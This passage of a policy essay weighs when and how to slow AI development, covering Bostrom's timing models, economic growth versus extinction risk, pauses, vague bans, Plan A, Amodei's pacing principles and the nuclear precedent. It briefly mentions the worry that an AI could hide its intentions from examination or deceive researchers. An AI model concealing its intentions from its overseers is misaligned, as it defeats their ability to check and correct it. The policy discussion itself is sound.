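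The launch date should also depend on test results. In another version of the model, the risk is unknown and could be anything from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, researchers test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch fairly soon after a run of passes and keep working after failures, which does better than any launch date fixed in advance. A permanent ban leaves no way to act on good test results, and a company that avoids going near an unclear legal limit has no system to test.

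### Objections from Häggström and other readers

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the push to speed up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65. He was surprised that Bostrom, whose earlier work helped persuade people to care about the far future, would count only people now alive. He accepts that Bostrom is open about this, but accuses him of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. If critics call the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish that analysis first and leave one that counts future people for later.

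Häggström also objects that the models measure how long and how well people live, when people care about much else, including, in his case, future generations. He expects that an ordinary person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would react with disbelief rather than answer 20% or even 1%. He also finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

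Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised some of the same points in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that people want their children to be happy, the world to go on and their surroundings to make sense to them. Ignoring this in an analysis, he argued, is like treating a patient's wishes as irrelevant to their surgery. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, but that it might be part of a more complex view, and he thought it useful to examine the parts separately. He said that caring about one's children is a reason for a later launch, but caring about one's parents is a reason for an earlier one. He agreed that a wish for humanity to continue needs the analysis he had set aside. An analysis of a surgery can still inform the decision to have it without settling whether the patient or someone else decides.

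This is a reasonable defence of the paper as philosophy, but it doesn't address Häggström's complaint about consent. Unlike surgeons, who ask their patients, AI companies have not asked the public for consent, and the Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that many people would refuse.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the choice of moral view determined the answer from the start. He said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom replied that governments do put present citizens far ahead of future ones. For example, they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on benefits for people now alive. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now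 alive is happy.

Habryka has the stronger argument, because even a modest concern for the future changes the results a great deal. Another reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years. The risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%, and people could still expect to live another 1,008 years, down from 1,120. It is uncertain how many people would accept this sacrifice. One participant cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

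Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. Under the now-or-never model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, yet it is arguably better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the results are equally bad, and that people who care about equality might object to such unequal outcomes. Both points are fair, but a company that knowingly launches a system with such a risk is doing more than letting technology advance.

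Other readers worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Death is the worst outcome in the models. If slower development also made servitude less likely, the best delay would be longer than any of the models imply.

Most of these objections concern a gamble on superintelligence. Someone could accept them all and still want near-frontier AI to advance as fast as possible, provided it added little to the risk.

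### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has modelled a trade-off closer to the one that near-frontier AI presents. As Bostrom summarises Jones's 2024 paper, a planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The answer depends on how much people value extra consumption. Economists often describe this with a utility function:

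*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here *c* is consumption per person and *ū* sets the value of being alive. The curvature, γ, controls how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the second term, and each doubling of consumption adds as much well-being as the one before. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

Suppose each further year of AI development raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. Because the percentage gain is ten times the risk, a planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year. The value Americans place on their lives implies a ratio of about six today. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

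| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A modest change in γ lowers the chance of extinction a planner would accept from one in three to one in twenty-five. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. On these numbers, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better, so no amount of growth could justify a risk above 14%. Economists commonly use values of γ between 1 and 3, so the model doesn't settle how much risk to take.

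It does suggest that higher incomes alone are a weak reason to accept much risk. Jones also found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces deaths, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. The medical losses from spillover are therefore likely to matter more than the economic ones. As a rough estimate, suppose AI would eventually add 5.8% to output, the ten-year figure for normal progress in the adoption calculation. A year's delay then costs each person 5.8% of a year's consumption. Extinction would take 40 years of life from each person, worth about 240 times a year's consumption. The delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.02 percentage points. If AI greatly sped up research, the gains and the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay could both be many times larger.

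Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have modelled how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful new technology that might prove harmful. Businesses that come to depend on the technology may be unable to switch back if it causes harm. People learn more about the danger over time, so in their model it is best to adopt slowly at first and faster as disaster comes to seem less likely.

A small example shows why irreversible harm matters. Suppose an industry gains 2 units by adopting a technology this year instead of next year. The technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and by next year it will be clear whether it is. If it is harmful, an industry that has already adopted it and can't switch back loses 15 units. Waiting gives up 2 units and avoids an average loss of 3, so the industry should wait. If the industry could switch back after losing only 5 units, the average loss would be 1, and it should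 adopt now.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly, contrary to the common view that a more promising technology deserves a quicker start. But their model is about which sectors use a technology, and the harm differs between sectors, so a single rule for the whole economy helps but generally isn't enough. For AI, this supports keeping strong models out of AI research and weapons while letting hospitals adopt them. It gives much less support to a slowdown in every field. The model also assumes that people keep learning while they hold back, but with AI they learn partly by using it.

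### Pauses that do harm or never end

Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a real pause could go wrong in many ways. One that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. Governments might exempt national security, so that work moved from civilian companies to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment research. Regulators might produce what he calls "safety theater", with paperwork that slows useful applications and crowds out real safety work. This last danger closely resembles the spillover that critics describe. Bostrom thinks a rule that allowed superintelligence once it met safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that the standards could be hard to write precisely enough.

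He also worries that a short pause could become permanent without anyone choosing that outcome, because each postponement would look sensible at the time. People might behave like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer.

In 2023, Barnett put the chance at between 10% and 50% that society would impose open-ended legal limits that held back advanced AI for more than ten years. Some moratoriums end quickly, such as the one biologists adopted in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a plan to close all its reactors. In the United States, building a nuclear plant remained legal, yet capacity hardly grew after 1990 as regulators tightened their requirements. The US case is an important precedent for spillover because nuclear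 growth slowed without legislators voting for a ban.

Barnett saw two reasons why an AI pause would tend to last. First, many people fear that an AI could hide its intentions even from close examination. If governments demanded proof that this wasn't happening, he thought developers might be unable to supply it for decades. Second, the overhang would grow during a pause, so ending the pause would look more dangerous every year. He also argued that a pause lasting many decades would probably need a global police state, because training would become cheap and any country that broke the agreement could become immensely rich.

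His range of 10% to 50% is a personal judgement, and the nuclear examples are imperfect parallels. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, while a country that gave up advanced AI might have no good substitute and face strong pressure to resume. But his concern affects the arithmetic even if the pause does some good, because each further year tends to reduce the risk by less. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, but the eleventh lowers it by only 0.7, which is about the break-even point if superintelligence would prevent every death. If the delay withheld only near-frontier AI that would prevent one death in ten, and lowered the risk just as fast, further delay would remain worthwhile for a little over thirty years. Spillover would probably lower the risk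 much more slowly, so it could stop being worthwhile far sooner, or never be worthwhile.

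## Slowing on purpose compared with slowing through fear of the law

A government that wants slower AI progress can limit the pace directly, or it can ban superintelligence and count on worried lawyers to slow related AI work. Supporters of a ban who welcome this side effect need to explain why it is as good as a deliberately designed limit.

Supporters' best reason for preferring a ban is political. Voters can easily understand a ban on superintelligence, while nobody has settled how a speed limit on AI would work. Leicht expects fast progress to frighten politicians fairly soon. He thinks they will ask for a clever way to slow it and, if nobody has one ready, use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or forbidding new models, so he argues for preparing better methods now. A supporter of a ban could reply that a clumsy slowdown is better than none in the meantime, but that depends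 on which developers it slows.

### Cautious and reckless developers

Suppose a company will gain *V* from a new model if the model is lawful and lose *L* if a court rules against it. If the chance of losing in court is *p*, building the model pays on average only when

*p* < *V* / (*V* + *L*)

An established company that could gain $1 billion from a model and has $19 billion to lose should drop the model once *p* passes 5%. A start-up that could gain the same amount but has only $1 billion to lose should carry on until *p* reaches 50%. If both companies' lawyers put *p* at 20%, the established company drops the model and the start-up builds it. Legal scholars call a firm like the start-up judgment-proof, because a court can't take more than the firm owns.

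The threat of prison reduces this difference, since the founder of a start-up has as many years to lose as anyone else. Frontier models are also expensive, and a law that punishes investors as well would make it harder for a reckless founder to raise money. But the threat deters people only to the extent that they expect to go to prison. If ten companies consider the same model and nine decide that the legal risk is too high, the tenth still builds it, and it is the company most likely to have underestimated the danger. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the general problem the unilateralist's curse.

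A law against recklessness can also penalise careful testing. A company that tests whether its model can hack may create a record that it knew the model could, while a company that never ran the test can say it didn't know. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors would have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

One advantage of unclear limits is that they keep companies from working just below a line. Suppose models become dangerous at 100 points on some test, and the test can be wrong by 5 points. If the legal limit is exactly 100, competition will push developers to 99, and some of their models will really be at 104. If the limit could be anywhere from 90 to 110, careful companies will stay below 90. American tax law uses vagueness this way. Courts can reject a scheme that follows the letter of the tax code if its only real purpose is to avoid tax,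 so sensible advisers keep their clients away from the edge. AI developers are also good at finding the edges of rules, as Kaplan's warning about limits on pretraining suggests.

However, legislators could get the same safety margin by setting a clear limit at 90, which would bind reckless companies as well as careful ones. In the 1980s, Richard Craswell and John Calfee also showed that moderate uncertainty about a legal standard tends to make people more careful than the law requires, but that great uncertainty can make them less careful. If a company can cut its legal risk from 30% to 3% by training a slightly weaker model, it probably will. If training the weaker model only cuts the risk to 27%, the company may as well build the strong model or nothing at all. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could easily put the leading laboratories in the second situation, because its precursor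 traits may already cover models they sell.

### A ten-year delay with rapid growth

The most detailed plan for slowing AI on purpose is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a story about a future the group recommends rather than predicts. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the group's announcement.

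In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how the delay works. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep training and selling AI there, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the limit, at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Billions of these AI systems then work on alignment in guarded data centres, and the governments allow superintelligence only when they are very confident it will be safe.

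Plan A is a slowdown only compared with an uncontrolled race. In the story, the economy grows by more than 10% a year and at times by more than 100%. Each citizen's share of the proceeds rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Growth this fast would itself be dangerous. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's within ten years (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). The governments therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that both sides monitor.

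The plan also gives reasons not to go too slowly:

- Treaties break down. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.
- Inspectors would miss some chips. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them, and that a country could use the other 1.5% to reach a decisive advantage in a little over a decade.
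- Better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train dangerous AI on university computers.

Alexander adds that the risk from wars and pandemics builds up during a delay. Together these are good reasons to decide in advance what a delay is for and when it should end, which nobody can do when the delay comes from lawyers' private guesses about a statute.

Some readers found Plan A too weak. One commenter on the announcement thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm that made AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted to stop them from sharing such ideas. The project replied that Plan A does try to slow research on algorithms, but that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant saw a problem with secrecy, because if both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run a superintelligence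 without the other finding out. The project also offers a stricter "Plan S", with a longer delay, and concedes that it might be better.

Others doubt that this could happen, or that it needs to. Semafor reported in July that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, reject the assumption that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Its reporter thought the plan read like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

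The growth figures are the least reliable part of the plan. They depend on AI doing nearly every step of research and production, which the evidence from programmers does not yet support. Alexander accepts that if AI produces only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the choice of plan hardly matters. Even with ordinary growth, though, a ceiling on the most capable systems lets businesses use everything below it without fear of prosecution, so it should sacrifice fewer benefits than a vague ban that slowed the frontier by the same amount.

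### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei has personal reasons to dislike delay. He began his career as a biologist looking for better treatments for major diseases, and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to find them. He says in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

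This optimism makes Amodei's proposal harder to justify. If such cures prevented half of all deaths, a year's delay would eventually lead to about 30 million more deaths, and it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. He supports slowing down because he thinks careful work can change the risk by much more than that. In his November essay, he argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

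His September plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company, agreement among democracies and their AI companies on the pace, and an attempt at an agreement with China. In November he turned part of it into five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the AI industry, describes them as follows:

1. Companies assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally.
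2. A government agency, or testers it licenses, examines the models. The government can block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies, with much the same access as employees.
4. A company waits before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
5. The government blocks models that pass certain levels of capability unless their safety and security have improved to match.

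Parekh notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up with an older model would have no reason to worry. In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds based on capability, because they reward companies for making their models safer.

Amodei would also keep some fear of the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approvingly quotes him as saying that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. Such liability is better targeted than the Act's precursor traits, because a company can reduce its exposure by testing more and adding safeguards. Under the Act, a careful company with a capable model is as guilty as a careless one.

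Amodei's proposal is also somewhat vague. It would let the government block a model that presented an "unacceptable risk", and Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable because risk assessment is poor. He still wants the government to have this power, but would rather slow AI by capping the computing used for AI research. Leicht warns that companies could get around such limits fairly easily. Under either rule, a company would at least deal with an agency instead of guessing what a jury might decide years later.

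Many critics, including Lifland, think Amodei asks for too little. Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt the 60- to 90-day wait Amodei recommends unless its competitors do too. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's idea of responsible development woefully inadequate, and points out that the company is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example.

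The other side has offered less detailed criticism. Parekh reports that the heads of several large AI companies welcomed the September essay within hours, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented and Washington called the idea a hoax. Amodei answers people who fear a loss of benefits by saying that he opposes a pause too. Models would keep improving under his plan, and he expects progress to still seem fast.

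### A line below the frontier

Anthony Aguirre's proposal is less restrictive than the Act but more restrictive than Amodei's. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised March 2025) distinguishes narrow-purpose AI from the general-purpose AI of the last several years. Aguirre wants to "close the gates" to general AI that matches or exceeds humans, and to build other things instead. The wording Gary Marcus preferred to the Sanders–Casar bill makes the same distinction. It permits narrow tools and general systems significantly below the current frontier in abilities such as programming and hacking, and requires an independent authority's approval for anything stronger.

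Aguirre's wording addresses Marcus's objections that the bill is permanent and too broad, because the authority could approve a single system without waiting for Congress to repeal a ban. The wording would also let a drug company use a general model that was excellent at chemistry but mediocre at programming and hacking, if anyone could build one.

The word "current" is ambiguous, which could cause trouble. If it means the frontier on the day the law passes, the permitted level stays fixed while the world changes. If it means the strongest system the authority has approved so far, each approval raises the permitted level for everybody. The law would then pace progress according to how quickly developers could demonstrate safety. "Significantly below" is about as vague as "greatly accelerate", but a company in doubt could apply to the authority.

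People who want faster progress will find this proposal too strict. Barnett's worry about pauses applies here, because developers might need decades to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. An authority that demanded such proof would turn the proposal into an open-ended ban. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably find the proposal too weak, since it controls AI systems but leaves researchers free to publish better algorithms.

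### Changing the pace

The table compares these proposals with a slowdown that comes from fear of an unclear ban.

| | Fear of an unclear ban | Plan A | Amodei's principles | Aguirre's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who slows down | Cautious developers first | All developers in both countries | Companies at or near the frontier | Developers of strong general AI |
| Safety research | May slow as well | AI systems do a great deal of it | Continues during waiting periods | Continues on permitted systems |
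| Who can change the pace | Courts or Congress | The two governments together | A government agency | An independent authority |
| Who decides to slow down | Company lawyers | The two governments | Legislators | Legislators |

For Leicht, the purpose of pacing is to let a government speed up when it is comfortable with security and slow down when AI threatens to overwhelm its institutions. If researchers found a reliable way to tell whether a model was deceiving them, an agency could shorten the waiting period the next month, but companies that had stopped because of an unclear statute would still be afraid of it. American federal courts generally don't answer hypothetical questions, so one of the companies might have to build a model and risk prosecution to find out what the law allowed.

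A company that slows down on purpose can also plan how to use the time. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this let the company move people to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Over 100 further staff are now moving from capabilities to safety and security work, according to Parekh. Anthropic supplied these figures itself, and the number of problems is little evidence of how serious they were. Still, a company that quietly drops a project on legal advice has no particular reason to move anyone to safety research.

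An adjustable limit is easier for industry to weaken, though. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators inside AI companies. Supervisors can do this job inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He says AI evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron.

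The bill Amodei now wants would give evaluators legal backing, which partly answers Karpf's objection, but it does not settle who would pay them. The objection applies more strongly to the essay that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's. According to Parekh, they want shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards, but they give the government no role in enforcing those limits.

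One advantage of a vague permanent ban is that no company can negotiate it away in private. But legislators can also protect a deliberate limit, for example by letting an agency lengthen a waiting period freely while requiring a public vote in Congress to shorten it.

### Nuclear power

The American nuclear industry, one of Barnett's precedents, shows how higher costs can slow a technology without a ban. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators ordered changes to half-built plants, and each extra year of construction added interest to the bill. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also hurt the industry. Utilities cancelled many reactors and burned more coal and gas than they otherwise would have.

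Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of such a switch in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, a 2019 working paper. Germany had shut about half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident. They used hourly power plant records to estimate how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, and they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, far more than even high estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste. Germany closed its reactors by law instead of making them too expensive to run, but pollution from the coal that replaces them does the same harm in either case.

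The precedent supports critics of spillover in two ways. A rule meant to prevent rare disasters caused many ordinary deaths that few people noticed. And in America, old reactors kept running while rising costs discouraged companies from building newer, safer designs. Fear of a superintelligence ban might similarly stop developers from replacing old models with better-aligned ones.

The comparison fails in other ways. Germany replaced its reactors with power plants whose pollution harms people, while a hospital that doesn't get next year's AI keeps the AI and the doctors it has. Some patients may still die whom the newer AI would have saved, but their number depends on how good that AI would have been, so nobody can estimate it from existing records, as one can for Germany from power-plant records.

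Even the worst reactor accident leaves most of the world unharmed, whereas superintelligence might kill everyone. If slowing AI killed 1,100 people a year, it would still save more lives on average than it took, as long as each year of delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 7.5 million. A good argument against closing reactors is therefore not necessarily a good argument against slowing AI. Reactors also stay where companies build them, whereas laboratories abroad could continue the AI work that American companies gave up and might then export the results.

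### What the public has agreed to

Legislators who pass a superintelligence ban take responsibility for stopping superintelligence. If the ban also delays a cancer drug, they can say they did not intend the delay, and the drug company can blame its lawyers. If legislators instead set an explicit limit on the pace of AI progress, voters know who set it and can demand a different one. Supporters who privately hope for the wider slowdown but tell voters that only superintelligence is at stake are asking them to consent to a slowdown they have not been told about.

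Supporters of slower AI progress may not need to be discreet about wanting it. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC (October 2026) reported that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. An open campaign for slower AI would start with considerable public sympathy, which weakens the argument that supporters must settle for a side effect.

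However, the question about speed did not mention any trade-off. A Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, came closer to doing so in spring 2025. It found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. This shows strong support for accepting some delay, but "more slowly" is an abstract drawback, and the question combined safety with data security, which people may value for different reasons.

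Neither survey measured how many people would accept a year's wait for a particular treatment, or how much safer AI would have to become in return. Pollsters could find out by telling one group that a slowdown would delay a new cancer drug by a year and another group that the delay would be five years, while varying how much the slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The answers would give legislators a much better idea of what pace the public would choose.
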